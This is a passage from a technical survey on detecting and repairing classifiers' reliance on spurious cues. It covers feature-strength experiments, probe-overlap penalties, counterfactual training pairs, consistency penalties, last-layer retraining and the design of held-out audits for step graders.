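Some direct evidence links invariance to accuracy. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) reports that image classifiers whose predictions changed less when the images were transformed were also more accurate, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image. But its measure of invariance also rises with the classifier's confidence, so it may partly reflect general ability. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary accuracy also correlated strongly with accuracy on new data across many models, though less so for some kinds of change, such as certain artificial image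 corruptions. An audit therefore needs to improve on what ordinary accuracy already predicts. It clearly can when a cue no longer predicts the label, as with Park and colleagues' two probes, which matched on ordinary accuracy but not on conflict images.

### Which feature a classifier learns

Some training sets contain no examples in which the cue and the content conflict, so a classifier can fit them by learning either one. Experiments in 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested which one classifiers learn. In one, a classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

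The experiments covered 37 features and 1,326 such contests. A single strength score for each feature, similar to a chess rating, predicted most of the results. When strengths were estimated from the other pairs, the stronger feature won 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a lie detector trained on data with a confounded cue will probably learn the cue.

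A feature's strength also depends on the training method, and its strength for probes was only weakly related to its strength for fine-tuned models. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuned models rely on it more but hardly affected probes. Strength predicts which feature a classifier will rely on more, but a developer still needs conflict examples to measure how much that reliance lowers accuracy.

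A related idea is to look for overlap between cue and content inside the model. Divyajot Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews had this cue, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% when none did. Singh then fitted one probe for sentiment and another for capitalisation. If their weight vectors are w and v, the overlap is

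|w · v| / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide.

Singh's repair adds a penalty on this overlap during training. The table shows accuracy on test sets where the cue was absent or uninformative.

| Cue, at 99% prevalence | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
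| Words shared by two sentences | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Words shared by two sentences | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

The repair experiments used a separate set of training runs, so Llama starts from 69.6% here rather than 49.0%. Accuracy on examples with the cue barely changed. The overlap in these runs was above 0.2 for capital letters and below 0.01 for the speaker prefix, so Singh proposes using the overlap to predict when repair will help.

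There is only weak evidence that passing the test predicts performance on new data. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which is an odd coincidence and makes replication important. In the earlier runs, the speaker prefix had about the same overlap in Llama as shared words did, and the gap between accuracy with and without the cue was 30 points. So a low overlap doesn't show that a cue is harmless.

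### Training on edited pairs

The most direct repair is to add the audit's edited examples to the training data. When an edit changes only the cue, the edited copy keeps the original label, and the classifier learns that the cue no longer predicts the label. This works well for the edited cue but can worsen errors from other cues.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a model in which the classifier takes a weighted vote over the content and the cues. Suppose a bird's appearance has weight 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. Each weight counts as positive if that feature points to the correct label and negative otherwise. The classifier is right when the weights add up to more than zero. Training on edits of a cue reduces that cue's weight to zero.

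| Image | No repair | Watermark edited | Background edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the watermark conflicts | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the background conflicts | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both cues conflict | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Editing only the watermark makes the classifier fail on images where only the background conflicts, because the watermark had helped offset the background. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. The lowest total still rises, from −3 to −1. Editing only the background makes every total positive, so a developer doesn't always have to remove every cue.

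The same pattern appeared in real photographs of birds with both background and watermark cues. Editing only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted. Editing only the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted. Accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, to 85.8% with edited watermarks, and to 98.2% with both edited.

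In a harsher test, Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as borders and tints, to pictures of cats and dogs, then trained a classifier on images with four of those cues edited. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four cues conflicted with the label, and the repair did not transfer to those cues at all.

Faulty edits matter more in training than in testing, because the classifier learns from them. When the edits changed only backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group was 93.4%. When Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edits but kept the old label, accuracy fell to 63.4%.

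Edits can also change the content and the label together, as in a sensitivity test. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied such edits for natural language inference. For example, an editor might turn an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word appears under both labels, so a classifier trained on such pairs may learn to check only verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

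They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of ordinary data or edited pairs and tested it on several types of edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs that differ by inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

The pairs improved performance on the type of edit they contained and reduced it on the others. Joshi and He also proved that, for a simple linear model, incomplete edits can be worse than none. In their setting, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the content's signal.

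Human editors can introduce new cues too. They often created contradictions by adding "not", which strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. On test sentences where a negation word was misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited pairs and 57.5% after training on ordinary examples. On MNLI, which draws its sentences from other sources, RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited pairs and 73.8% without them. A wider variety of edits did improve accuracy on MNLI, even when the amount of training data stayed the same. These models are old, but Alavi's 2026 results are consistent with these findings, as are those of *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), which found that counterexamples mainly improved accuracy on similar examples.

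A more encouraging result comes from pairs that differ in logical validity. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Navyansh Singh, 2026) examines a fallacy detector that often flagged sound arguments containing words such as "therefore". Singh added 703 pairs of arguments with matching form and opposite labels. In one pair, both arguments start with a man who hasn't eaten for 12 hours, but one concludes that he is "probably hungry" and the other that he "must be a terrible guitar player".

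The detector's F1 score on ordinary test data hardly changed, from 86.2% to 86.6%. On 300 new arguments, mostly from Reddit, the share of valid arguments it flagged fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fallacies it missed fell from 16.0% to 4.7%. About 60% of the valid arguments contained misleading phrases like those the pairs were meant to neutralise. These results are good evidence that the repair works on a new source of text, but they don't test unrelated cues. The detector still tended to miss appeals to pity, for example. Singh also used these 300 arguments to choose how often to repeat the pairs in training, so the final figures are probably somewhat optimistic, and they all come from a single training run.

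The best evidence that training against one cue can reduce reliance on others comes from language models that reason before answering. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes training a model to respond consistently with and without biasing text in the prompt. Training against one bias also reduced biased reasoning under eight others. This may be because different biasing prompts work through a shared tendency, such as deferring to hints, while a coloured border and a tint have little in common.

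### Penalising differences within pairs

A developer can also penalise the classifier directly when its outputs differ within a pair. Alavi's method minimises

label loss + μ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p(x) and p(x′) are the predicted probabilities for the original and the edited copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they are identical, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The term requires no label, but it also forces agreement when a faulty edit has changed the content. When 10% of Alavi's edits were faulty, accuracy on the worst group was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

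Training can also satisfy a penalty by making the better output worse. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% on one version of a task and 50% on another. A penalty on the gap falls to zero whether both rates become 10% or both become 50%. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that symmetric penalties do push performance on the better version towards performance on the worse one. The label loss counteracts this, but the penalty can still reduce accuracy.

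They solve this by pairing questions that a program can mark, such as multiple choice, with open-ended versions that need a less reliable judge. They treat the program-marked version as a fixed target, so the penalty changes only the model's behaviour on the open-ended version. They report a 33.49% improvement in consistency on unfamiliar prompts and a 12.71% improvement in accuracy across groups of familiar prompts. For a grader of steps, the natural target would be its output when the closing line is missing, since that output can't depend on the stated answer.

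### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) do in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, takes much less compute.

1. They trained a network in the usual way.
2. They assembled a small set of other examples in which every combination of label and cue was equally common.
3. They discarded the network's last layer and kept the rest fixed.
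4. They trained a new last layer on the balanced set.

The method works if the network has already learned the content but gives the cue too much weight. One bird classifier, trained on images where the background always matched the bird, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% but reached 94% with plain grey backgrounds.

The table compares accuracy on the worst group with average accuracy, weighted to match the training data.

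| Task | Cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Language inference | Negation | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Every repair raised accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy on familiar data. The gains were much smaller on new kinds of data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of ordinary images and images with altered textures. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.2% on paintings and other renditions and from 39.8% to 40.7% on corrupted images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.0% to 74.5%.

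The benefit of retraining comes mainly from the balanced examples. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the data in both stages of training. Retraining helped substantially only when the new data were better balanced than the original data. This is a problem for graders of reasoning, because solutions with valid steps and wrong answers are rare.

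The method also fails if the earlier layers never learned the content. In Alavi's experiments, a last-layer repair of a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 95.7% on the worst group of bird photographs. On the cats and dogs with four artificial cues, where the network was not pretrained, the repair reached only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network reached 71.3%.

When nobody has labelled the cue, developers can give more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, since these are often conflict examples. This method, called Just Train Twice, depends on the first model making mistakes. In Divyajot Singh's experiment with capital letters, Llama made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples. Giving those 7 more weight resulted in 67.9% accuracy without the cue, slightly below the 69.6% from ordinary training.

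### Why the final audit needs different edits

If a classifier was trained on answer swaps, testing it on answer swaps shows whether the training worked, but not whether the classifier now uses the steps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this as a general weakness in how researchers evaluate repairs, and warns that removing one shortcut can lead a model to rely on another.

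Reusing a test to choose between versions of a grader also makes the chosen version look better than it is, even if the developer never trains on the test. Suppose 20 versions all have a true flip rate of 5%, and the developer tests each one on the same 400 pairs. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will be about 3%. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of pairs would remove this bias.

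Alavi derives a bound on the error rate for edited data that has the same requirement. Let e be the error rate on ordinary data, f the share of accepted edits that change the prediction, and d an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that change the correct label. For any mixture of originals and single edits, the error rate is at most

e + f / (1 − d),

plus an allowance for sampling error. With e = 2%, f = 3% and d = 6%, the limit is about 5.2% before the allowance. The examples and the check for faulty edits must be new, because the developer has already used the old ones to choose the edits and the classifier. The bound also assumes that the accepted edits are representative of the data, and it doesn't cover other cues or several edits at once.

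When eight redundant cues pointed to the same label, changing one rarely flipped the prediction, because the others still pointed to that label. A test based on flipped predictions detected no reliance on the cues in three of Alavi's five training runs, while one based on score changes detected all eight cues. A final audit should therefore record scores and include examples with several cues changed together.

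The final audit can differ from the repair in three ways, and each supports a broader conclusion:

- **New examples, same edit.** If the repair swapped stated answers, the audit swaps them in solutions to new problems. This checks that the classifier hasn't just memorised the training pairs.
- **Same cue, new editing method.** The audit rewrites the closing line with a different model or removes it altogether. This checks that the classifier hasn't learned to recognise one editor's style.
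- **New family of cues.** The audit changes the success status or the place where the text stops, neither of which the repair touched. This checks whether the repair reduced reliance on endings in general, and whether the classifier has moved to another cue.

The developer must not use the held-out family in any decision about the repair, including when to stop training. If the classifier fails on that family and the developer adds its edits to the training data, the next audit needs a different held-out family. Since no set of edits covers cues that nobody has thought of, the developer also needs new, unedited traces with independent labels for the steps, including enough conflict examples to measure accuracy on them separately.
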